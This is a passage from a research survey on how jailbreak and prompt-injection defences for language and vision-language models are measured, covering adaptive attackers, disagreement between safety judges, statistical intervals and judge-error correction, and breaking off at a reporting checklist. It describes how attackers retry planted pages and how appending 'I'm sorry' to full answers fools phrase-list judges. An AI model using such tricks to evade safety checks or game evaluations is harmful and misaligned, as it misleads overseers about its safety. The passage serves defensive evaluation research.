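The result of an adaptive test means little unless readers know what the attacker knew. In *AttriGuard* (2026), the attacker has a description of the defence and can see which of the agent's actions it blocked. Ma and colleagues' attacker doesn't know which defence is in place, but still raised the compromise rate against PIGuard, a text detector, from zero on fixed attacks to 28.0%. Progent, which restricts what the agent may do, resisted the same attacker. A defence that passes Ma and colleagues' test could still fail against an attacker who knows its design.

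The number of tries matters just as much. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models that sort security alerts, with an attacker trying to get real attacks dismissed. The attacker succeeded against the smaller model in 22% of cases on the first try and 56% within eight tries, excluding cases that the model dismissed anyway. Against Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded in 17% of cases on the first try and still only 17% within four. Gemini 4 looks much stronger, but part of the gap between 56% and 17% may exist because the attacker had fewer tries against it.

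Testers also need to report what feedback the attacker receives. Someone trying to extract an application's hidden instructions can't easily check whether the text they get is genuine, so *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tests adaptive attacks under three assumptions about feedback. In the web-agent benchmark, the attacker can see a detector's explanations or DeAction's full response, which a real service might hide.

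The stopping rule determines what the final rate measures. *RATION* (2026) allows up to 200 runs per task and stops at the first success. Zhang and colleagues also stop their search at the first success, but then test the chosen page in three new runs. If a page works 10% of the time by chance, an attacker who loads it up to ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success, but each new run still has only a 10% chance. The 65% figure measures the risk from a jailbreaker who can retry and needs only one answer, while the 10% figure measures the risk from a planted page that many users' agents will each visit once.

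Anyone comparing defences should report whether each one faced an attack adapted to it. The *RATION* paper acknowledges that it adapted its attacks only to its own defence, so its results may make the other defences look stronger than they are. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) identifies the one defence it didn't have the budget to attack adaptively.

### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests are easy to run and give every defence the same inputs. Results from adaptive tests are harder to compare, because a difference between two defences may reflect the effort or luck behind each attack. AutoAttack shows that a good fixed suite can also expose many weak defences, and WARD's failure on the new pages shows the same for web agents.

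Many real attackers don't seem to adapt much either. SecurityWeek reported that Google scanned public web pages for planted instructions and found few advanced attacks, although malicious attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan covered text in standard web pages and left out social media, so it provides little evidence about instructions in pictures and none about jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, despite their results.

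A defence that an attacker can eventually beat may still be worth having if it makes attacks take more tries. If each try independently succeeds 20% of the time, an attacker needs five tries on average, and a defence that cuts the rate to 2% raises this to fifty. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* points out that more tries also give the operator more chances to notice. This protection is weaker if the attacker can run a copy of the defence, because the operator can't see the tries that fail there. The transferred pages in the web-agent benchmark suggest that the attacker wouldn't need the same agent.

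## How the scoring of answers changes the measured result

Fixed and adaptive tests both need a judge to decide which answers are harmful, and published results can differ widely even with no defence involved. The typographic attack FigStep has at least three published success rates on undefended LLaVA-1.5-13B: 92.90% from Zong and colleagues, who developed VLGuard; 70.47% from Wang and colleagues, who developed AdaShield; and 53.2% from Guo and colleagues.

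### One model, one attack, three baselines

| Study | FigStep questions | Judge | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | 500 | list of refusal phrases | 92.90 |
| Zong and colleagues | 500 | Llama Guard | 88.14 |
| Wang and colleagues | 430 | another list of refusal phrases | 70.47 |
| Guo and colleagues | 500 | not stated beside the result | 53.2 |

The choice of questions explains very little of the spread. FigStep has 50 questions on each of ten topics, and Wang and colleagues set aside seven per topic to build and check their prompts. By Zong and colleagues' count, LLaVA refused about 36 of the 500 questions. Even if all 36 were among the 430 that Wang and colleagues kept, the success rate would still be 91.6%. (A rate of 92.90% is 464.5 out of 500, so the VLGuard figure must contain a small error or come from a slightly different number of answers.)

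Both teams' printed examples also use the same typed instruction beside the picture. A more likely cause is the list of phrases that count as a refusal. In *Appendix For AdaShield*, this list includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also "avoid", "regret", "Hello!" and "It's important to note". An answer that explains how to commit fraud and avoid detection therefore counts as a refusal. Wang, Liu and colleagues took most of the list from FigStep's developers and added phrases they noticed during their own evaluation.

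Answer length may matter too. Zong and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a listed word. Separating these causes would require scoring one set of answers with both lists.

The 53.2% is harder to explain. Zong and colleagues got about 90% with either of their judges, so if Guo and colleagues used a similar judge, the model must have given different answers. A stricter judge can't be the whole explanation either, because Guo and colleagues report a higher rate than Zong and colleagues for the same model on VLGuard's harmful pictures, 87.10% against 55.88%. Differences in both directions suggest that the two teams ran the model differently, for example with different system prompts, but the published details aren't enough to confirm this.

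Guo and colleagues reprint the other two baselines in separate tables, with the drop that each defence achieved. VLGuard lowers FigStep's success rate on this model by 92.90 points, and AdaShield's adaptive version lowers it by 60.00. The baselines themselves differ by 22 points, so about two thirds of the 32.90-point gap between the drops would remain even if both defences had stopped every attack.

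Benchmarks with their own harmful requests give even lower rates. Without a defence, FigStep succeeds against LLaVA-1.5 50.5% of the time in the tests by Weng and colleagues, but only 15.47% of the time in *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), where an answer must be fairly detailed to count as a success.

### What each kind of judge gets wrong

Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't assess what the answer contains. It counts refusals whose wording isn't on the list as successful attacks, as happened with Qwen2.5. It also counts a confused description of the picture as a success.

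A classifier such as Llama Guard checks the whole answer, but can miss harm that comes from the purpose of the text. In an example from Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered a request for a fake product review with an enthusiastic review of a smartphone. Llama Guard labelled it safe, presumably because it resembles any other review, while the phrase list counted it as a successful attack. Because of such misses, Zong and colleagues used the phrase list as their main judge.

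In their results, neither judge is always stricter than the other. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for undefended models. The AdvBench requests are typed, with an added instruction telling the model to begin by agreeing.

| Model and test | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2, FigStep | 93.60 | 78.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unsafe XSTest questions | 26.50 | 11.00 |
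| LLaVA-1.5-13B, AdvBench | 74.23 | 82.14 |

After VLGuard training, FigStep's success rate on LLaVA is zero under both phrase matching and Llama Guard, so the choice of judge doesn't affect that result. It does affect one other result, the success rate of plain harmful requests on one trained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is 0.19% by phrase matching and 10.00% by Llama Guard. The 10.00% may be a misprint, since Llama Guard found no successes for the other three trained versions of that model.

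Papers that use Llama Guard as the judge can also use different versions of it. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) scores FigStep answers with Llama Guard 3, a later version than the one Zong and colleagues used.

A general language model can follow a detailed scoring guide, but its verdict depends on the guide and on what material it is given to judge. GPT-4 apparently counted InstructBLIP's descriptions of harmful pictures as harmful answers in Weng and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues describe a GPT-based check in which the judge sees the answer and the safety rules for the topic but not the question, so it could easily label the smartphone review as safe. The judge's instructions define "safe" as fully following the rules and "unsafe" as directly and fully breaking them, which leaves no label for an answer that partly breaks them.

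People can recognise a fake review if they know the request, but they disagree about what counts as harm. FigStep's ten topics include legal opinions, financial advice and health consultation, so a rater who considers ordinary advice on these subjects harmless could never report a success rate above 70%. Guo and colleagues found two VLGuard requests labelled unsafe that they thought posed minimal risk. Raters without technical training may also mistake code that only looks like malware for real malware.

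Images make the judge's task harder because the harm may not appear in the answer. In one VLGuard example, the user asks what a picture is about, and MiniGPT-v2 replies that a woman in a brown dress and sunglasses is standing in front of a window. The phrase list counts this reply as a safety failure because VLGuard labels the picture harmful, but a judge that reads only the reply would find nothing harmful in it.

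When an attack encodes a request, the judge needs the plain-language original to tell whether the answer fulfils it, but the defence must not see that original. In their study of eleven attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that their test code had given the plain request to the two rival defences, ECSO and SemanticSmooth. Correcting this changed the best-of-suite rates by −4 to +7 percentage points.

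### Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare two judges is to count how often they agree. That can mislead when most verdicts are the same, since two judges who each call 90% of answers harmful at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of answers on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each judge gave the same number of "unsafe" verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

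Zong and colleagues published the numbers for such a comparison. One of them judged 100 answers without knowing GPT-4's verdicts.

| | GPT-4: safe | GPT-4: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: safe | 39 | 8 | 47 |
| Person: unsafe | 11 | 42 | 53 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agreed on 39 + 42 = 81 answers, so pₒ is 0.81. By chance, they would both say "safe" 0.47 × 0.50 of the time and both say "unsafe" 0.53 × 0.50 of the time, which makes pₑ 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.62.

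Zong and colleagues picked the answers so that GPT-4 had called exactly half of them unsafe. Suppose instead that it had called 90 of 100 unsafe, as might happen with a strong attack, and that its "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts were each right as often as before. Agreement would rise slightly, to 83%, but kappa would fall to 0.40. A kappa from one test therefore doesn't apply to another with a different share of harmful answers.

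### Phrases against Llama Guard

Guo and colleagues calculated kappa between a phrase list and Llama Guard for a range of models and attack datasets. Most values were close to zero or negative, so the two judges agreed about as often as chance would predict, or less often. They conclude that a defence can look strong under one judge and weak under the other.

This result and that of Zong and colleagues, who found the two methods generally in line, can both be true, because Zong and colleagues compared totals while Guo and colleagues compared verdicts on individual answers. If two judges each call 90 of 100 answers harmful, their totals match even if the ten remaining answers are completely different for each judge.

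Two judges that agree about as often as chance can still agree very often. At the VLGuard rates for LLaVA-1.5-13B on FigStep, 92.90% and 88.14%, chance agreement is 83%. Even if the judges never called the same answer safe, they would agree 81% of the time, with a kappa of about −0.10. Guo and colleagues show their kappa values only in a chart, without the underlying counts, so the actual share of disagreements is unclear.

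Their result still matters because it means that the judges label different answers as the exceptions. The exceptions hardly affect the success rate of a strong attack on an undefended model, but when a defence leaves only a few successful attacks, the same kind of disagreement can determine whether the defence appears to work.

### An apology that passes for a defence

Guo and colleagues also showed that scoring answers with a phrase list can make a model look safer when it isn't. They instructed three models to answer every query and then say "I'm sorry", and FigStep's measured success rate fell to nearly zero on all three.

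The measured refusal rate on MM-Vet's ordinary picture tasks rose from zero to nearly 100%. Yet InternVL2, the best of the three models at following instructions, lost only a little accuracy, so it was still answering the questions. The two LLaVA models lost somewhat more accuracy.

If a tester measured over-refusal with the same phrase list, the problem would be obvious, because the fake defence would appear to refuse everyone. If the tester scored attacks with the phrase list but ordinary tasks by accuracy, the defence would look almost perfect. Wang and colleagues evaluated AdaShield this way. The adaptive version also uses phrase matching to decide which prompts to keep, and the language model that writes them is instructed to aim for replies that begin with "I am sorry". The method therefore optimises for the words that later count as success. The GPT-based check could have tested for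 this, but the appendix tables don't include its results.

AdaShield does provide some real protection, though. Weng and colleagues, using the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 as judges, found that its adaptive version cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 50.5% to 0.6%. Their result is better evidence than the developers' own, because neither judge should score an answer as safe just because it contains an apology.

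### A rule with three scores

In OmniSafeBench-MM, Jia and colleagues give each answer three scores instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Harmfulness (H), from 1 to 10, measures how bad the consequences would be if someone acted on the answer. Alignment (A), from 1 to 5, measures how fully the answer addresses the request. Detail (D), also from 1 to 5, measures how much a person could do with the answer without looking anything up.

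An answer breaches safety only if H ≥ 3 and A ≥ 3. Detail then decides the grade:

- Grade 4, complete success: a breach with D of 4 or 5
- Grade 3, partial success: a breach with D of 3
- Grade 2, borderline: a breach with D of 1 or 2
- Grade 1, no success: no breach

Only grades 3 and 4 count towards the attack success rate. The invented answers below, all to the same harmful request, show how grading can give a different verdict from a phrase list.

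| Answer | Phrase list | H | A | D | Grade | Three-score verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines the method in two vague sentences | success | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | failure |
| Gives full instructions, then says "I'm sorry" | failure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | success |
| Explains at length how to stay safe, with no listed phrase | success | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | failure |
| Describes the picture without understanding the request | success | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | failure |

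The vague outline counts as a safety breach under the new rule, but not as a successful attack. Such answers seem to be common. When Jia and colleagues tested five attacks on MiniGPT-4, success rates ranged from 15.40% to 62.93%, and average detail from 1.93 to 2.87. They attribute the low rates mainly to the lack of detail.

They also point out that a model may leave out details because some of its safety training still works or because it lacks the information. The rule treats both cases alike, which suits someone measuring how much practical help an attacker gets from a model today. It is less suitable for comparing defences, because a defence that only made answers vaguer would lower the success rate without detecting any harm. A short insult or a one-line false rumour may also do damage despite scoring low on detail.

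Jia and colleagues take high average detail scores under FigStep and a similar attack as confirmation that successful attacks produce explicit instructions, but those averages appear to include answers to failed attacks. GPT-5 has one of the highest averages for FigStep, 3.70, although the attack succeeded only 4.20% of the time. Most of that detail must have been in answers that didn't count as successes, such as long explanations or safe alternatives. Averaging only the answers to successful attacks would test the claim better.

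Jia and colleagues say their rule mirrors a human expert's judgement, but they report no comparison with human ratings. They also don't name the judge that assigns the scores.

### Checking the judge against people

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of their judge, GPT-5 mini, with labels from people who rated a sample of the answers without seeing those verdicts. Kappa was 0.68 for whether an answer was harmful and 0.79 for whether it was a refusal. Refusals may be easier to agree on because they are usually visible in the wording, while judging harm requires considering what someone could do with the answer. Some of the difference in kappa could also come from the different shares of harmful answers and refusals.

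They then had a second model score the same stored answers. It was consistently more lenient, so the attack success rates fell. But for all five guards, the three set-ups (guard alone, with transcription and decoding, and with re-screening as well) stayed in the same order. Comparisons within their study are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves, and comparing one of those rates with another team's would mix the effect of the defence with that of the judge.

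High agreement alone is weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy than it looks. In *JALMBench*, annotators disagreed with three of the judge's 180 verdicts, which is 98% agreement, but calculating kappa also requires the number of answers in each class. If nearly all 180 answers were obvious refusals, for example, the judge would have had few chances to make mistakes.

### Small errors and many tries

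Judge errors matter more when an attacker gets several tries, because one false "harmful" verdict is enough to count the model as failing on that request. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time. A model that never gives a harmful answer would then appear to fail on 2% of requests with one attack, and on about 20% (1 − 0.98¹¹) with eleven attacks, as in Zhang and colleagues' best-of-suite rate.

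The 600 randomly edited recordings in *JALMBench* are a more extreme case. With 600 tries per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 45% of requests if the judge's errors were independent. The actual effect is probably smaller, because a judge tends to repeat the same mistake on similar answers. The effect also depends on the defence, since a judge has little to misread in a fixed refusal message but could make a new error on every try if the defence lets the model write a long, cautious reply.

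## A procedure for measuring the gap between defences

If a judge makes more mistakes on one defence's answers than on another's, two equally effective defences can appear to differ. Unequal attacks, requests or refusal rates can have the same effect. Anyone who reports that one defence beats another therefore needs to say which difference they mean and rule out the other explanations.

### What "the gap" can mean

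Let a(D, A) be the success rate of attack A on a model with defence D, and a(0, A) the rate without a defence. The share of successful attacks that the defence removes is its relative reduction:

ρ(D, A) = 1 − a(D, A) / a(0, A)

| Gap | Measure |
|---|---|
| Between two defences on one attack | difference in points: a(D₁, A) − a(D₂, A) |
| Between attacks for one defence | worst case: the largest a(D, A) over the attacks tested; spread: the largest ρ(D, A) minus the smallest |
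| Between two target models | ρ on one model minus ρ on the other |
| Between a published and a repeated result | the change in a(0, A) and, separately, the change in ρ |
| Between two rankings | the share of pairs of defences that swap places |

A defence's effect can look different when measured in percentage points rather than as a relative reduction. SARSteer removed about the same share of successful AJailBench attacks in its developers' test as in the re-run by Liao and colleagues. But the success rate fell by 30.8 points in the developers' test and only 8.1 points in the re-run, because far fewer attacks in the re-run succeeded without a defence.

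Relative reductions are unreliable when the undefended attack rarely works. VLGuard's relative reduction for MML attacks against LLaVA-1.5 is −69%, which sounds disastrous but probably reflects only a few more harmful answers. For such attacks, the raw counts are more informative.

The last measure in the table shows how weakly defences' rankings on two attacks can be related. Thirteen defences form 78 pairs, and in the GPT-4o results from Jia and colleagues, 38 of those pairs have opposite orders on CS-DJ and MML. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so knowing a defence's rank on CS-DJ is almost no help in predicting its rank on MML.

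### Average against worst case

QGuard and MLLM-Protector have the two lowest average success rates in the GPT-4o grid, and AdaShield has the third lowest. The table shows how their results, in per cent, change with the summary used.

| Summary | QGuard | MLLM-Protector | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four attacks | 5.6 | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| Worst attack | 18.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 |
| Average without CS-DJ | 1.3 | 2.9 | 13.5 |
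| Average without FigStep | 6.6 | 6.3 | 16.1 |
| Average without MML | 7.5 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Average without HIMRD | 7.1 | 6.6 | 16.1 |

QGuard has a better (lower) average than MLLM-Protector, but MLLM-Protector does better on the worst attack, which is CS-DJ for both. Leaving either FigStep or HIMRD out of the average also puts MLLM-Protector ahead of QGuard. If MML is left out instead, AdaShield has the lowest average of all thirteen defences, QGuard drops to fifth and MLLM-Protector drops to seventh.

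A plain average treats the four attacks as equally common. An operator who knows better can weight them, using

weighted rate = Σ w(A) · a(D, A)

where the weights w(A) add up to 1. Suppose CS-DJ has weight w and the other three attacks share the rest equally. QGuard then has the lower rate as long as w is below about 29%, and MLLM-Protector has the lower rate above that. Equal weighting puts w at 25%, so a small change in assumptions about attackers reverses the order. Logs of past attacks can help to set the weights, but they contain only the attacks that somebody noticed.

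Which summary to use depends on how attackers behave. Use of a weighted average is appropriate if they pick a method without knowing the defence, the worst-attack rate if they have learned which single method works best, and the best-of-suite rate if they switch methods from one request to the next. The published grid isn't detailed enough to calculate the best-of-suite rate, but it must lie between 18.7% and 22.5% for QGuard and between 14.9% and 23.5% for MLLM-Protector, so either defence could have the lower rate.

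The average and best-of-suite success rates can move in opposite directions. In their study of eleven attacks, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of paraphrases that SemanticSmooth makes of each request from five to ten. Eight of the attacks became weaker, and the average success rate fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the best-of-suite rate rose from 81% to 83%.

Both kinds of summary depend on the choice of attacks. Adding three near-copies of FigStep to a suite would pull the average towards FigStep's result without testing anything new. A defence that faced four attacks will tend to look better on the worst-case and best-of-suite rates than one that faced eleven.

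### Comparing at the same over-refusal rate

To compare two defences fairly, a tester needs their success rates at the same over-refusal rate. Here is an invented example with two guards, each at three thresholds.

| Over-refusal rate | Guard A's attack success rate | Guard B's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 15% |
| 10% | 16% | 13% |
| 20% | 10% | 12% |

If guard A's default setting has 20% over-refusal and guard B's has 5%, A is ahead by 5 points when the two are compared at their defaults. With a budget of 5% over-refusal, B is ahead by 7 points, and with a budget of 20%, A is ahead by 2. Neither guard is better at every budget, and a plot of attack success against over-refusal shows where their curves cross.

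The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one or more over-refusal budgets before looking at any attack results.
2. Using harmless requests set aside for tuning, find the setting of each defence that comes closest to each budget without exceeding it.
3. Keep those settings fixed and run the attacks, along with a second set of harmless requests.
4. Plot both rates for every setting and compare success rates at each budget.

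Step 3 needs new harmless requests because the tuned setting may fit the first set by luck. Choosing a separate threshold for each test set, as QGuard's developers did, skips this check.

Warning prompts and safety training have no threshold, but testers can vary other things, such as the wording of the prompt or the share of ordinary examples in the training data. If a defence has only one setting, testers can make a rough comparison by supposing that it is applied to a random share q of requests and the rest are left undefended. The pair of rates would then lie on the straight line between the undefended and defended operating points.

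For example, in the audio results from Feng and colleagues, over-refusal was 17.1% without a defence, 30.7% with VoiceShield and 46.1% with the defensive prompt. Applying the prompt to only 47% of requests would match VoiceShield's over-refusal. Averaged over the three attacks that make a single try, the success rate was 23.9% without a defence and 8.8% with the prompt, so with this mixture it would be 16.8%, compared with 10.6% for VoiceShield. VoiceShield is therefore better on these attacks at equal over-refusal, although the prompt looks better in the published figures.

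This doesn't prove that VoiceShield would beat a milder prompt, because a milder prompt might do better than the mixture. The calculation also fails for the attacks that retry each request 20 times, because some of the tries would reach the undefended model.

Target models refuse some harmless requests even without a defence, so over-refusal can mean either the total refusal rate on harmless requests or the increase caused by the defence. Zhang and colleagues used the total as their main measure, because every refusal affects users, whatever its cause, and also reported the increase. LlamaGuard-3 with transcription, decoding and re-screening brought the total to 35.5% on Qwen2.5-VL and 63.8% on InternVL3, but it added 9.7 points on Qwen2.5-VL and only 4.0 on InternVL3. InternVL3 refused 59.8% of these requests by itself, so no add-on filter could have kept its total within a 50% limit.

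### How much could be chance

Many of the tests use only 100 harmful requests. If 10 of them get a harmful answer, the measured rate is 10%, but the rate over all similar requests could be well above or below that. The usual 95% interval, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 4.1% to 15.9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that in simulations with 100 questions, such intervals contain the true value only 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when no attack succeeds, which would imply certainty that the defence is perfect.

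Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 10 successes in 100 it runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. For no successes in 100 it runs from 0 to 3.7%. With 150 successes in 1,500, also a rate of 10%, it narrows to between 8.6% and 11.6%.

These formulas assume that the requests are independent. Five noisy pictures for the same request, as in CIDER's test, provide less information than five different requests. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave accurate intervals for clustered questions at all sample sizes.

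If two defences were tested on the same requests, comparing them by whether their intervals overlap wastes information. McNemar's test uses only the requests on which the defences disagree. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an exact version for checking whether a modified model has become worse. If the two systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, so the test calculates how often such tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

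In this invented example, defence A fails on 20 of 100 requests and defence B on 10, but the failures overlap differently.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 8 | 0 |
| Only A fails | 12 | 20 |
| Only B fails | 2 | 10 |
| Neither fails | 78 | 70 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.013 | 0.10 |

The Wilson intervals are the same in both cases, 13.3–28.9% for A and 5.5–17.4% for B, and they overlap. Yet only case 1 gives fairly good evidence that B is better. A reader who has only the two percentages can't tell the cases apart. For SemanticSmooth's rise from 81% to 83%, Zhang and colleagues report that the extra paraphrases protected four requests and exposed six others. The p-value is 0.75, so the safest reading is that doubling the paraphrases made no difference.

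Running many tests produces some false findings. With 20 comparisons between equally good defences, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 64% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 here, and case 1 would no longer meet it. Zhang and colleagues applied this correction to 20 comparisons of attack success and, separately, to the matching comparisons of over-refusal. Correcting only one set would have made the results in the other look more certain than they were.

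The GPT-4o grid allows 312 comparisons, 78 pairs on each of four attacks, so the corrected threshold would be about 0.00016. If each rate comes from 1,500 requests, QGuard's lead of 0.2 points on the average is about half its standard error, so it could easily be chance. MLLM-Protector's lead of 3.8 points on CS-DJ is nearly three times its standard error, with a p-value of about 0.005. That is good evidence if the comparison was planned in advance, but weak evidence if it was picked out of all 312. The individual answers would allow a paired test, which might be more decisive.

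Intervals and paired tests account for chance in which requests are sampled, but not for differences between runs. When Zhang and colleagues ran their whole grid three times, individual best-of-suite rates typically moved by about 3 points, but by as much as 8 on one target model and 10 on the other, even though the models weren't choosing words at random. Nearly all the comparisons they relied on kept their direction, which is more reassuring than any single p-value.

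### Correcting for judge error

A judge's errors have two parts. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. If α is the true attack success rate, the rate to expect from the judge is

measured rate = sensitivity · α + (1 − specificity) · (1 − α)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical statistics that solves this for the true rate:

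α = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a measured rate of 8%, sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95, the estimate is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 3.5%. In 100 answers, the judge would wrongly flag about five harmless ones and correctly flag about three harmful ones. False successes outnumber real ones even at a 5% error rate on harmless answers, because most answers are harmless when a defence works well. A measured rate of 4% would give a negative estimate, so the judge's errors alone could account for every measured success.

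The corrected 3.5% is a better estimate than 8%, but it is imprecise, partly because sensitivity and specificity are estimated from answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the 8% comes from 500 answers, and people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 8.6%. With 1,000 labelled answers of each kind, it runs from 0.5% to 7.0%.

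The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between defences. Suppose two defences both have a true rate of 3.5%. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 for the first, which lets the model write long, cautious replies, and 0.99 for the second, which mostly returns a fixed refusal. With a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, the measured rates are 8.0% and 4.1%. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.95 gives 3.5% and −1.0%, which widens the false gap from 3.9 to 4.5 points and makes the second defence seem perfect.

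Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data, using judges to grade two models' answers to exam questions. The measure J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign, so the less accurate model appeared better.

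Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the test answers differ from the labelled ones, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is really harmful. Fiedler's analysis of what happens when that condition fails agrees with their result. The condition is doubtful for jailbreaks, where answers range from a fixed refusal to half-decoded text. People should therefore label a sample of answers for each defence and attack, and testers should correct the rates only if J is reasonably high. Fiedler warns that a measured difference in J compatible with zero isn't enough to show that shared error rates are safe.

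*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four text models under five kinds of attack, and found that common safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. Judges would be more accurate across all answers, but when attackers make many tries, the difficult ones decide the result.

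*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates differently, by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. Precision falls as the true success rate falls. The judge in the example above has a precision of about 40% when the true rate is 3.5% and 95% when it is 50%. Multiplying a defended model's rate by the precision measured on an undefended model would therefore correct it far too little.

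### When two success rates are comparable

A comparison between two different quantities is invalid even with a perfect judge and a large sample. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates estimate must be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that the rates must measure those quantities accurately. In the paper's analogy, comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another fails the first condition.

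Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published comparison in which one text attack succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. For the first figure, a request counted as broken if at least one of 392 answers was harmful, while the second used one answer per request, so the comparison mixed the strength of the attacks with the number of tries. They also sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 requests, without any jailbreak, and 83% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The best attack in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge.

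If an attack gets 20 tries, a test of a defence should also give plain harmful requests 20 tries, with and without the defence. Otherwise, a tester can't tell whether the defence counters the attack's method or only the repetition.

The test requests can also undermine validity. In the same earlier study, Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests labelled as forbidden political activity and judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven. On a set like this, a defence that refuses more scores higher for refusing legitimate users.

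Equal overall accuracy doesn't make a judge fair either. In one of their calculations, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses harm more often in one system's answers and raises false alarms more often in the other's.

These conditions rule out most comparisons across papers in this field, including the one between VLGuard's and AdaShield's original FigStep results. Two papers can still support the same conclusion about a defence, for example that it stops printed words but not noise. To measure the exact gap, somebody has to rerun both defences under the same conditions.

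### Contaminated tests, privileged defences and old models

A test set is contaminated if the model, the defence or the judge has learned from it. The target model may have trained on public requests such as HarmBench's, which lowers its undefended rate. All defences on that model then start from the same lower rate, so the contamination distorts comparisons between them less than it distorts the rates themselves. Contamination of a single defence is worse, because it gives that defence an advantage over the others.

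Zhang and colleagues checked for this by repeating their grid on 100 HarmBench requests they hadn't used in their design. Of 32 matched comparisons between the old and new requests, two had p-values below 0.05, about what chance would produce, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is good evidence that they hadn't fitted their defence to particular requests. But both sets came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show that the rates would hold for requests from elsewhere.

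Their checks also found a less obvious fault in the attack that translates requests into classical Chinese. The language model that prepared this attack had refused 26 of the 100 requests, and its refusal messages were included in the test as if they were attacks. This made every defence look slightly better. The fault changed the best-of-suite rates by at most 6 points, but it could be found only by reading the inputs.

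Harmless inputs need the same attention. One version of Zhang and colleagues' harmless picture set kept the typed request beside the picture, and a text-only guard blocked 74% of the inputs. When they removed the typed text, which most of the picture attacks also lack, the guard blocked none.

A test can also give a defence information it wouldn't have in use, such as the unencoded request in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' comparison or the clean recording in SPIRIT's safety test. To catch this, a tester can list everything the defence reads and identify where each item would come from in a live service.

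Rankings of defences can also go out of date as target models change. A ranking measured on GPT-4o may not hold for a newer model that reads pictures better or refuses more. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only models with public weights, partly because companies update or withdraw hosted models without notice. The researchers also found that commercial services often suspended accounts for sending harmful requests, which can interrupt a test and leave an unrepresentative set of answers.

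Moving to the newest model can leave a defence little to prevent. Undefended Qwen3-VL-8B gave so few harmful answers to HADES requests that JRS-Rem prevented only one or two per 100 requests. The best compromise is probably to use an older open model, which others can run again years later, together with a current model and attacks that still work on it. Testers should remeasure a hosted model's undefended rate each time they test a defence, because a rate from a few months earlier may describe a different model.

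### A reporting checklist

Individual verdicts are the most useful thing to publish, since readers can use them to calculate best-of-suite rates, run paired tests and apply new weightings. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such problems often cannot be corrected afterwards without detailed records. In the table, "well supported" means that measurements or mathematics show that omitting the item can change the conclusion. "Judgement" marks advice that seems sensible but has little direct evidence.

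| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
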